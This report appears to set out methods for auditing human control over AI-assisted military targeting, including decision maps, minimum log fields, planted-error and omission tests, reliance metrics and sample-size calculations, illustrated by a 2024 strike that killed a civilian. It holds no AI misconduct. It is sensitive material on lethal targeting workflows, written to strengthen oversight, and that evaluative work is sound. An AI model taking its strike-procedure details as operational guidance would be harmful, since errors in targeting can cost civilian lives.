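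Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They have a good argument, because the two analysts who approved the label on the truck pressed the same button, though only one had examined the image. An official can show legislators that every strike was approved and the procedure was followed, but legislators would need to see what each reviewer looked at to know whether anyone exercised judgment.

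### Mapping the decision

A check should start from one decision, such as whether to strike a vehicle, because a check that starts from the software tends to become a test of the software. The inspector first lists every point at which someone or something narrows the choice, names an object, ranks it or approves it. Watching the staff at work is the best way to do this, because the written procedure may include steps they skip and omit shortcuts they all use.

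The inspector then marks the points where software acts and writes down who controls the settings at each one. If nobody in the headquarters knows who set the alert threshold, that is already a finding. For each marked point, the inspector states the suspected effect and chooses evidence that would reveal it. For the truck, the map might look like this:

| Point in the decision | What the software does | Suspected effect | Evidence that would reveal it |
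|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Proposes entries from existing records | Staff carry an outdated entry forward | The date of each entry's last check, and a fresh check of a sample |
| Imagery scan | Boxes vehicles that score above a threshold | Analysts miss launchers that have no box | What an unaided group finds in the same footage |
| Label | Calls the truck a "launcher" | Analysts accept wrong labels or reject right ones | First judgments, and decisions on labels that testers know to be right or wrong |
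| Queue | Sorts nominations by confidence | Staff never open the lower ones | Which nominations staff opened, by rank |
| Strike options | Lists aircraft and batteries | The commander never considers waiting | Options that planners write down before seeing the list |
| Summary | Condenses several reports | Disagreement between sources disappears | A comparison with the original reports |
| Approval | Shows expected civilian deaths beside a cutoff | The commander checks the cutoff instead of weighing the harm | Decisions on cases with equal estimates but targets of different value |

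The suspected effect has to be specific enough that the data could show it to be false. "On dusty images, analysts accept at least one wrong label in five" can be checked by counting, while "analysts rely too much on the label" is so vague that almost any result would fit it. The inspector and the commander should agree on the figure before collecting any data. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide that whatever rate they find is acceptable.

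The inspector should also look for cases where officers wrongly reject the software's advice, as well as cases where they wrongly accept it, since the Israeli experiments on strike approvals pointed to distrust of AI. An inspector who looks only for deference would miss an approving officer who ignores the software's correct warning that a building is on the no-strike list.

Few units can examine all seven points at once. They have good reason to start near the top of the table, because the people further down can't correct what never reaches them. But checking for omissions takes more work, since people have to search the raw footage again. A unit with only a week might learn more from a careful check of the labels than from a hurried check of the imagery scan.

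### A strike that nobody could trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One of the strikes, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

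Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that when journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

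The two answers could both be true, although Airwars sees a contradiction between them. An investigation will find no indication of AI if the files have nowhere to record it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they didn't examine the technology used in choosing the target. The case doesn't show that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death, but if the second answer is accurate, CENTCOM can't rule it out, and nobody can learn from the strike whether the software or its users need correcting.

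The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's computer vision work, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products that may be a partial remedy. If this disclosure had stayed attached to a nomination through to the strike file, CENTCOM could have answered the journalists' first question. Recording only whether AI was used will become less useful as software comes to contribute to nearly every target, so the file should also record which steps the software performed.

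### The minimum record

Seven fields would let an inspector investigate most of the effects in the map. Each field has a limit the inspector should know before relying on it.

| Field | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Whether the person's answer changed after the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Items shown and withheld | Which alternatives the person could have chosen | Whether they would have chosen another |
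| Order and wording | Whether a rank or label could have steered the choice | Whether it did |
| System version, settings and confidence | Which model and threshold produced the advice, and how sure the system claimed to be | Whether the advice was right |
| Sources opened | That the person never looked at a piece of evidence | That they read what they opened |
| Time spent | That a review was too short for the required checks | That a longer review was careful |
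| Final decision and reason | What the person decided and how they explained it | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

The first judgment is the field a force is most likely to leave out, because collecting it interrupts the work. But without it, an inspector can't tell whether analysts agreed with the software or deferred to it. Suppose two cells each review 1,000 labels and accept 985, an override rate of 1.5 percent. In one cell, the analysts initially disagree with the software in 15 cases and keep their own answer every time. In the other, they initially disagree in 60 cases and give way in 45, so they defer in three-quarters of their disagreements. They may be right to defer if the software is better than they are, but checking that requires cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

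If each first judgment takes a minute, collecting them for 1,000 cases a day would use almost 17 of the ten reviewers' 120 working hours. Collecting them for a random 5 percent of cases would take 50 minutes in total. Reviewers will probably look more independent in this sample than they usually are, because people seem to resist wrong advice better once they have committed to an answer. If acceptance rates are much higher in the other 95 percent of cases, the inspector has reason to suspect that reviewers aren't forming their own views in those cases.

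It is hard to log everything a system withholds because it leaves out so much. A model that scans a road with 1,000 vehicles a day can at least save the location of the original footage and a score for each vehicle, which takes very little storage. An inspector can then see which vehicles fell just below the threshold. These records don't help with an option that nobody entered, like the jamming unit missing from the colonel's planning tool. To catch that, the log should include a copy of the resource list the tool used, so that someone can compare it with the equipment the colonel's unit actually had.

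The log has to save the screen as the person saw it, including the order and wording, because a later update may change the layout or turn "possible launcher" into "launcher". If the person used a language model, the log also has to include the question and the full answer, because asking again may produce a different answer, as the repeated runs in the nuclear benchmark showed.

The version field should include the age of the data as well as the age of the model. At Minab, the software could have been working perfectly with an entry that was years out of date. A date beside each entry would let a reviewer see that nobody had checked a building since, say, 2012, and let an investigator establish whether the reviewer could have known the entry was out of date.

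Records of time spent and sources opened are most useful for showing what a reviewer didn't examine. If she approved a file after four seconds without opening the video, she didn't examine the video for that decision. If the file stayed open for nine minutes, she may have studied it or been doing something else. People can also change their behaviour once they know that supervisors count these two fields, for example by opening every image without looking at any of them.

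Reasons are weaker evidence because people may write them to justify a choice they have already made. They still help if they mention something specific. Another analyst can check "lifting arm visible in frame 3", whereas "consistent with reporting" would fit nearly any file. If a form requires a reason for every refusal, it should also require one for a random sample of approvals, so that refusing isn't always slower.

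The record also has to cover cases that ended without a strike. Otherwise an inspector can't calculate how often reviewers reject advice or see the correct nominations they turned down. A single case number should link the records about the truck, from the first yellow box to any later report of civilian deaths. CENTCOM apparently lacked this link for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

Who may read the log, and for what purpose, will affect how honestly analysts fill it in. If commanders use it to punish analysts for slow work or frequent refusals, analysts will learn to write entries that look right. A force could keep routine reviews separate from discipline and give investigators full access after a suspected unlawful strike. Analysts would still know that the log might be used against them, but most entries would be used to correct the system.

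### What the official guides specify

*DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Department of Defense guidebook on testing during development, tells testers to study people as well as software. It calls testing critical in several human areas, including human-systems integration (fitting a system to the people who use it) and calibrated trust. It argues that such testing avoids costly rework and keeps the design in line with operational needs.

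In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), Helmer, Boardman and colleagues argue that testing should involve users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for deployed AI that requires continued monitoring. A conventional cockpit display may stay the same for years, so a single study of how pilots use it can remain valid for some time. A targeting model may change within a month, and its users' habits may change even without an update.

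The most detailed list of measures is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode's group in Denmark compiled with 49 participants from military, technical, legal and other fields. It lists 54 practices by stage, from initial planning to a system's retirement. Before development, planners should ask whether routine use would weaken human skills. Testers should examine how the interface affects users' decisions, commission independent audits, and retest after updates. In operations, units should log the targeting process and collect data as an aircraft's black box does. They should also have ways to slow the system down, override it or have several operators review a target.

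Under the toolkit, testers should use "precise metrics" rather than a checklist, but its practices don't name any metrics. It also calls for "appropriate levels of documentation", with stricter requirements for high-risk systems, but doesn't list what a log should contain. The project left these details open deliberately, reasoning that no single solution would suit every armed force. That is reasonable for pass marks, since a force can tolerate more missed errors when counting trucks than when identifying people. It is less convincing for the log, because an inspector will want to know what the reviewer saw and decided, whichever system the force has bought.

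The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system does, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. This corresponds fairly well to the first three conditions set out at the start, which concern alternatives, time, evidence and the ability to refuse, but it doesn't cover the fourth, that a different reading of the evidence would have led to a different decision. An analyst might understand the model, have seven minutes per image and be free to reject any label, yet click "accept" every time without looking. She would have the capacity the toolkit describes but not use it, and only a record of her behaviour would show this.

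### Why trust questionnaires aren't enough

A questionnaire asking people how much they trust the system is the easiest test for calibrated trust, but an average level of trust can't show whether they rely on the system in the right cases. The score still has some value, since general trust in AI did affect reliance in the nine-country aircraft survey. A questionnaire also takes only a few minutes, needs no classified data and lets a programme office compare scores from year to year.

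Suppose a system gives 100 labels, 90 of them right. One analyst accepts the 90 right labels and rejects the ten wrong ones. A second accepts 81 right labels and nine wrong ones. Both accept 90 labels, and both might truthfully tick "I usually trust this system". The first analyst's reliance is perfectly calibrated, but the second accepts right and wrong labels at the same 90 percent rate and so adds nothing to the software's accuracy.

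People are also bad at reporting what influenced them. A survey of confidence would have been misleading in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where the chatbot made people more confident even after errors. Soldiers may also have been taught in training to verify every output, and many will say they do, and some will believe it.

Pressure to approve can also make reviewers act against their own judgment. If a hurried reviewer approves nominations she distrusts, her questionnaire answers will look like algorithm aversion, but her logged approvals will look like automation bias. Retraining her to trust the software less won't change what she approves, because she already distrusts its nominations.

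Questionnaires are better suited to detecting that sort of pressure. A log can show that an analyst approved every nomination on a night shift, but the inspector has to ask her, preferably in confidence, whether she felt free to refuse one.

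## Testing with planted errors

An inspector can test whether analysts would catch the software's mistakes by planting one, such as a crane labelled as a launcher. Waiting for the software to make that mistake itself could take months, and she might never find out which labels had been wrong.

### The basic procedure

1. The tester collects cases with known answers. Footage from a training range works well because someone there knows what each vehicle was. Old strike files are a weaker source, since the force may never have confirmed what it hit.
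2. The analyst sees the image without any advice and records a first judgment.
3. The advice appears on the screen she normally uses. In some cases the tester has made it wrong.
4. The analyst records a final judgment, and the log saves how long she took and what she opened.
5. The tester compares both judgments and the advice with the true answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this sequence from older research on human advisers. They gave participants feedback on two practice cases and none after that. A military tester should also hold back the results until the end of the test, because analysts who are told they were wrong after each planted error soon learn how many to expect.

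Pairing the cases directly tests the fourth condition of agency, that the person would have decided differently if their own reading of the evidence had been different. The tester puts the same label, "launcher, 91 percent", on a picture of a launcher and on a picture of a crane taken from the same height. An analyst who accepts both labels in one pair may have made an honest mistake. If she accepts both in most of 20 pairs, her decisions depend on the label rather than the picture.

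Recording a first judgment seems to help people resist wrong advice, so a second group should see the advice immediately, as in ordinary work. An unaided group should judge the same cases without it. If 30 percent of the second group's answers repeat the wrong label, and 12 percent of the unaided group's answers contain the same mistake, the advice accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points.

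It is uncertain how much it matters whether people see the AI's prediction before or after making their own. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment that compared the two orders, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

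### Choosing the errors

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was about 86 percent accurate. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the model's advice was wrong on half of them. If the reviews had been drawn at random, each participant would have seen only about two wrong answers. Raising the share of errors lets a tester learn more from each hour of an analyst's time. But it also gives the analyst good reason to distrust the system, so she may check far more carefully than she would with one that is nearly always right.

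A tester can measure this effect by varying the error rate between groups. One group might get wrong advice in 5 percent of cases, close to the rate in the field, and another in 30 percent. If the first group follows a much larger share of the wrong advice it gets, the system's good record is making people less careful. A version that needs fewer participants uses one group, gives it mostly right advice for the first two-thirds of the session, and puts most of the errors in the last third. People may also miss late errors because they are tired, so some sessions should have the errors early.

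The kind of planted error matters as much as the number, and most should be errors that analysts could detect from the available evidence. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which don't. If all of a system's errors are random, a person who cares only about accuracy should always follow the system when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate. An analyst who accepts a wrong label on a picture that shows only dust has not overlooked any visible evidence. A few cases that the evidence cannot settle are still worth including, to test whether analysts ask for another drone pass or accept the label anyway.

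| Planted error | What following it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A crane on a clear image, labelled "launcher" | The analyst didn't look at the image, or looked only for confirmation |
| A dusty image of a fuel truck, labelled "launcher" | She doesn't know the conditions in which the model fails |
| A school that an old database entry lists as a barracks | She didn't open a second source |
| A launcher, labelled "bus" | She accepts advice that there is nothing to worry about |

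The planted errors have to include both false nominations and missed targets, as the last row shows. If every planted error is a false nomination, an analyst who rejects everything will catch them all and appear vigilant.

Where possible, testers should plant errors the model has actually made. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false. A hurried tester may instead invent a crude error, such as a tractor labeled "launcher". Analysts will catch crude errors, and the unit will score better than it deserves. Testers also have to keep the planted nominations out of the real target database so that nobody later mistakes one for a genuine target.

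### Withholding an alert

In an omission test, the tester takes footage that contains a launcher and removes the yellow box, so that the software appears to have missed it. An analyst who scrolls past may have relied on the software, or the launcher may have been so hard to see that anyone would have missed it. Comparing the analysts who use the software with the unaided group can show which is more likely. Suppose ten launchers have no box, and unaided analysts find seven on average, while analysts with the software find four. The missing boxes then account for about three of the six launchers that the second group missed.

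Asking analysts for first judgments would spoil this test, because an analyst who has to write an answer for every clip will search every clip. The test therefore has to compare groups. Most of the clips without boxes should contain no launcher, as in ordinary work, or the analysts will soon learn to search them all.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) distinguish how people respond to an alarm from how they respond when there is none. The two responses are partly independent, so an analyst might question every box and still never search outside the boxes. The right amount of trust can also differ between the two cases. In one of their experiments, the better of two warning lights was right 82 percent of the time when it signalled a defect and 91 percent when it didn't, so people had reason to trust it more when it gave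 no warning.

People who rely on an alert system also turn to other tasks when it gives no alerts. Analysts in the test should therefore have their usual second task, such as answering messages. Without it, they would watch the footage more closely than they do on a normal shift.

### Two rates instead of one

After the trials, the tester needs to calculate two rates. Both exclude cases in which the advice agreed with the first judgment, because those cases can't show whose view prevailed.

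- The correction rate is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- The holding rate is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same definitions. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, which avoids the flaw in the West Point figures for aversion.

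In the hotel-review experiment, people who received only advice corrected 30 percent of their errors and kept their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. When the software also highlighted the words behind its answer, people corrected 39 percent of their errors and kept their own answer in 69 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. The increase in corrections was borderline statistically significant, and the decrease from 72 to 69 percent could easily be due to chance. Neither group was clearly more accurate than it had been without advice.

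Either rate can mislead when reported alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their errors than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but held firm less often than people who saw no explanation. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so there is no evidence that they had become better at spotting it.

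A single figure can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Two teams each have 200 trials in which the advice conflicts with their first judgment. Each trial has only two possible answers, and the advice is right in 120 of the trials.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 96 of 120 (80%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 80 (64%) |
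| Switched overall | 128 of 200 (64%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |
| Held firm when the advice was wrong | 48 of 80 (60%) | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Right final answers | 144 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

Both teams follow the advice in 64 percent of the cases where it conflicts with their own judgment, so they look equal on this figure alone. But Team A switches twice as often when the advice is right as when it is wrong, while Team B switches equally often whether it is right or wrong. If Team B had accepted every recommendation, it would have been right in 120 cases instead of 106.

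The overall figure of 64 percent is what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. It also describes a measure for numerical answers, the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. An officer who first expects ten civilian deaths, sees an estimate of four and settles on seven has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure could help test whether estimates of civilian harm anchor the people who read them, provided some of the estimates are wrong.

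Researchers haven't agreed on one set of measures. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main approaches and little research on whether they are valid in different fields. A tester can avoid choosing one by recording whether the first judgment, the advice and the final judgment were each right or wrong, and publishing the counts for all eight combinations. Others can then calculate the rates they prefer.

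### How well a team tells good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and radar engineers use to study how well someone separates a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one score called d′ ("d-prime"). In this model, conflicting advice varies in how convincing the analyst finds it, and she switches whenever it is convincing enough to pass a certain threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. The score d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that how convincing the advice seems follows a bell curve for both right and wrong advice, and that the two curves have the same width.

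The formula is d′ = z(switch rate when the advice is right) − z(switch rate when the advice is wrong), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For Team A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.1. For Team B, the two z values are 0.36 and 0.35, so d′ is about 0. For comparison, the better warning light in Douer and Meyer's experiment caught 87 percent of defects and gave a false alarm on 13 percent of good items, which gives a d′ of 2.3.

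A score of 0 means that the team can't tell right advice from wrong, however often it follows the advice. Teams with the same score can differ in how willing they are to follow advice. Suppose a Team C switches in 60 percent of cases where the advice is right and 20 percent where it is wrong. Its d′ is 1.1, the same as Team A's, but it is more cautious. It follows 16 wrong recommendations where Team A follows 32, and refuses 48 right ones where Team A refuses 24. Team C is preferable if following wrong advice is more than one and a half times as bad as refusing right advice, which a commander has to judge.

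This helps to interpret the results of training. A stern lecture about automation bias could turn Team A into Team C. The unit would follow half as many wrong labels, and its officers might conclude that the analysts had learned to spot them, even though d′ had not changed.

The formula doesn't work if someone switches in all or none of the cases, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count of switches and one case to each total. Team averages can hide an individual who never checks, so testers should calculate the rates for each person when there are enough trials.

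### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues object to the usual practice of calling it over-reliance whenever someone follows wrong advice. Suppose an analyst can't make out an object in an image, and the system is right about 95 percent of images of that kind. Following the system is a sensible bet, even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the better bet.

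The comparison splits the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues imagine a second ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but chooses the best cases for doing so.

Team A and Team B illustrate the method if we assume the images contained enough evidence to settle every case. An ideal decision-maker would then follow the advice 120 times and be right in all 200 trials. Both teams followed it 128 times. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 128 times would accept all 120 right recommendations and eight wrong ones, and be right 192 times. Each team therefore made eight errors because it followed the advice too often. Following it in the wrong cases caused another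 48 errors for Team A and another 86 for Team B.

Guo and colleagues express these losses as a share of the largest gain the person and the AI could make by working together. Always following the advice gives 120 right answers and the ideal gives 200, so the possible gain is 80. Reliance loss is 0.10 for both teams, and discrimination loss is 0.60 for Team A and about 1.08 for Team B. The best achievable score would be lower than 200, because no one can settle some of the images. Guo and colleagues treat the perfect score as an upper limit and estimate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the better choice for each group.

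The split helps a commander choose a remedy. Telling analysts the system's true error rate may be enough if the loss comes from following it too often. If the loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, analysts need to know where the system fails, and a general warning would achieve little. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

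Another experiment used fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from adding their judgments to the AI's. A test like that can't reveal much about how well people and AI work together. Before running a large test, a force should check whether its unaided analysts know anything that the software doesn't. If they don't, the force should ask what purpose their review of the software's output serves.

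### How much the person contributes

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It measures how much of the uncertainty about a person's decision remains once the system's output is known. If the output fully determines the decision, the person has contributed nothing of their own.

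The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. With X for the person's decision and Y for the system's recommendation, the score is

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X) is the total uncertainty in the decision, H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty of the pair. Anyone using the measure should copy the formula from the 2018 paper. Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) both print H(X) where H(Y) belongs in the numerator, which gives wrong scores whenever the two differ.

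Suppose half of a system's recommendations are to strike and half are to hold, and a reviewer rejects both kinds equally often. Her decisions are then evenly split, so their entropy, H(X), is 1 bit. If she follows 80 percent of the recommendations, the uncertainty about her decision once the recommendation is known is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits.

| Share of recommendations followed | Responsibility score |
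|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects and lets an operator decide whether to engage. In their model, if the system's d′ is more than double the operator's, a rational operator scores below 0.2, even though she makes the final decision on every object. This quantifies Bode's point that a human in the loop may have little influence. Whether the operator has to authorise each engagement or can only veto it also makes no difference in the model. But the model leaves out time, and a tired operator with five seconds to object is in a very different position from one who has to authorise the engagement.

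The score measures independence from the system, not judgment. A reviewer who accepts or rejects each recommendation by coin toss scores 1. One who rejects a random fifth of them scores 0.72, the same as a colleague who rejects a fifth because she has found an error in each. A reviewer who carefully studies every image and agrees with an excellent system 99 percent of the time scores 0.08, and so does one who means to accept everything but rejects 1 percent by accident. The measure correctly gives 0 to someone who always does the opposite of what the system recommends, because the recommendation still determines every decision.

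Planted errors can partly fix this weakness. A tester who knows the true answers can check how much that knowledge reduces the remaining uncertainty about a reviewer's decisions. It removes all the uncertainty for the reviewer who rejected only wrong recommendations and none for the one who rejected a random fifth. Planting enough wrong labels will also distinguish the careful and careless reviewers with 99 percent agreement, because the careful reviewer will start to disagree.

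A high responsibility score can go with worse decisions. In the first of Douer and Meyer's 2019 experiments, 60 students sorted rectangles into long and short with the help of a red or green light. When students who found the task hard had the better light, their responsibility score was 0.46, while the model's optimum was 0.12. The students and light together had a d′, a measure of how well they told long from short, of 2.0. The light's own d′ was 2.3, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light. This report calls this algorithm aversion, and a commander who used the responsibility score as a target would have encouraged it.

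A person may also have good reason to overrule a more accurate system. In Douer and Meyer's weapon model, an operator whose d′ was a third of the system's normally scored below 0.1. The score rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 when her weighting of the two kinds of error was very different from the designers'. An officer who thinks killing a bystander is far worse than missing a launcher should reject many recommendations from a system whose designers didn't share that view, even if it classifies vehicles better than he does. He would lose marks for this on a test that counts only right and wrong labels.

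### How many trials a test needs

Small tests can produce impressive results by luck. If a unit follows none of 20 wrong recommendations, its true rate of following wrong advice could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Comparing two groups takes many more trials. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new display has cut the rate from 20 percent to 10 percent. She needs about 199 trials with wrong advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, if she accepts a 5 percent chance of a false finding.

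That figure assumes independent trials, as if each came from a different person. Results from the same person tend to be similar, because a careless analyst is careless in many trials. The usual correction multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. With ten trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The tester then needs about 557 trials per group, or 56 people.

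Adding more trials per person has diminishing returns. At this correlation, one person's trials never provide more information than five independent trials would, so each group needs at least 40 people, even if each person works through hundreds of cases.

Only trials in which the analyst's first judgment was right and the advice was wrong count towards these totals. If analysts' first judgments are right 80 percent of the time and the advice is wrong in 20 percent of cases, each analyst needs to review about 63 cases to produce ten usable trials. If the advice is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, each analyst needs to review 250, which takes more than four hours at a minute per case. This is the strongest practical reason for making errors more common in the test than in real use.

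Few headquarters can spare 112 analysts, but a tester needs fewer if the same people use both displays, because differences between people then largely cancel out. If the new display affected everyone about equally, 16 people with ten usable trials on each display would be enough. Half should start with the old display and half with the new one, so that practice and tiredness don't favour either. Douer and Meyer balanced the order of their two warning lights in this way.

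This design can't detect differences between groups of people, such as new and experienced analysts, unless the differences are very large. A unit with 12 of each could detect a difference between rates of 10 and 40 percent, for example. If the unit finds no difference, it should report how large a difference it could have missed. Units that run the same test can pool their counts, which is another reason to publish the counts in full.

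### Tired people, and people who know they are in a test

Douer and Meyer gave their students 50 trials to learn the task and scored the next 50, a block they considered short enough to avoid fatigue. A short block is right for measuring what people can do, but a targeting cell works 12-hour shifts, and a commander also needs to know how people perform near the end of one. Testers can run a short session first, then plant errors at the beginning, middle and end of a full shift. If analysts reject 80 percent of wrong labels at the start and 50 percent at the end, shorter shifts may help more than a new display.

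Analysts who know they are being tested will probably look harder at every image. Hiding the test completely is difficult and may make people resent it. It is better to tell analysts that some exercises over the coming months will contain planted errors, without saying which. They may still be more careful than usual, but few people can keep up extra effort for months. Planting errors in live work would give a closer picture of how analysts normally behave, but it carries greater risks.

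The tester can check how artificial the session was by comparing its log with those from ordinary work. If analysts spent 90 seconds on each image and usually opened the video during the test, but normally spend 25 seconds and rarely open it, the test measured what they can do when they try. If they scored well, they probably have the skill but lack the time or the habit; if they scored poorly, extra time alone probably won't help.

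The stakes of a real strike are harder to reproduce. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer, and Douer and Meyer deducted two points for letting a defect through and one for rejecting a good item. Neither incentive resembles pressure from a superior who wants a strike approved before the aircraft run low on fuel. An exercise can recreate some of that pressure with a queue of normal length and an officer who asks why a nomination is taking so long. It can't recreate the knowledge that people may die, which might make analysts more careful than they are in the test or more reluctant to approve anything.

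## Testing for framing, missing options and lost skill

Testing with planted errors only works if the tester can mark an item right or wrong. The colonel whose planning tool offers bombing and shelling but not jamming sees two accurate entries. An officer whose strike form opens with "engage now" already selected may also see accurate facts. Both could catch every planted error and still be influenced by the screen when they decide. To detect that influence, a tester has to change the screen, the evidence or the available tools and see whether the decision changes too.

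### The same facts on two screens

In a randomised presentation test, comparable officers read versions of the same case that differ in one feature of the display, such as the order of the options, a label, the default or the wording. A computer should assign the versions at random, because if the day shift gets one version and the night shift the other, tiredness could explain any difference. Kahn and colleagues used this method at West Point when they varied what cadets read about the adviser's testing.

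In an invented example, a planning tool lists three courses of action against a bridge, one of which is to watch it for another day. The tool lists watching first for 80 officers and third for another 80, with identical descriptions. In the first group, 44 officers (55 percent) choose it, compared with 20 (25 percent) in the second, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 80 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80), or about 7.4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 16 to 44 points.

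Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and because the assignment was random, the list position must have caused it. The officers' reading of the evidence can't explain it, since both groups had the same evidence. The best estimate is that at least 30 percent of these officers would have chosen differently with the list in the other order. The share could be higher, because any officers who prefer the last item on a list partly cancel out those who prefer the first.

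The result doesn't show which officers the order of the options influenced, or whether watching the bridge was a good choice. The tester also can't learn from it what share of officers would have chosen that option from a neutral list, because every list has an order. The effect might be much smaller when one option is clearly best.

Officers may also have a good reason to favour the first item if the tool normally puts its best option at the top. A tester can check this by telling half the officers that the order is random. If the preference for the first item disappears in that group, officers were relying on the ranking, and the tester can then check whether the ranking is reliable. If the preference remains, they may be reading the top of the list more carefully, or stopping once they find an acceptable option.

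A test of wording needs two versions that contain the same facts. "Hostile" conveys more information than "unknown", so officers may be right to react differently to the two labels. "80 percent likely to be a launcher" and "20 percent likely to be something else" make a better comparison. Before the test, people who aren't taking part can list the facts in each version. If the two versions produce different lists, the tester should rewrite them.

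Few headquarters can spare 160 officers. Twenty officers could instead read eight different cases each, four in each version, which also produces 160 answers, although these contain less information than answers from 160 people. If 25 percent of officers choose an option when it comes last, a test with 80 independent answers per version has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 21 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30 percent versus 40 percent, with the same probability takes about 356 answers per version. A unit that tests 20 people and finds no difference therefore hasn't shown that its display is neutral.

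A tester can also vary how many plans the officer sees. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) distinguishes a "human approver", who receives one plan, from a "human selector", who receives several. In its simulations, a vehicle crossed a minefield under various divisions of work between a person and an AI. Changing only the division of work significantly affected the results, and the combined performance didn't reliably fall between the person's and the AI's alone. The simulated people followed fixed rules, so the study can't show how officers would behave, but a similar test with officers would be simple. If, for example, 85 percent approved a plan shown alone and 40 percent chose it from a list of three, more than half of the approvals would have depended on the absence of alternatives.

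### Options that nobody put on the list

Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that early military systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins, but they give no data. Measuring this narrowing requires a group working without the system to build its own list of options from the raw material.

The group needs the commander's intent, the order, the intelligence reports, a map and a list of the equipment the unit actually has. If it gets the tool's resource list instead, it will also leave out the jamming unit. Its members shouldn't have used the tool on similar cases, because they may reproduce the tool's usual options from memory. They should also have about as much time as a real staff would, or the test will partly measure the value of extra time. Several small teams working separately will probably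 find more options than one large team that settles on its first idea.

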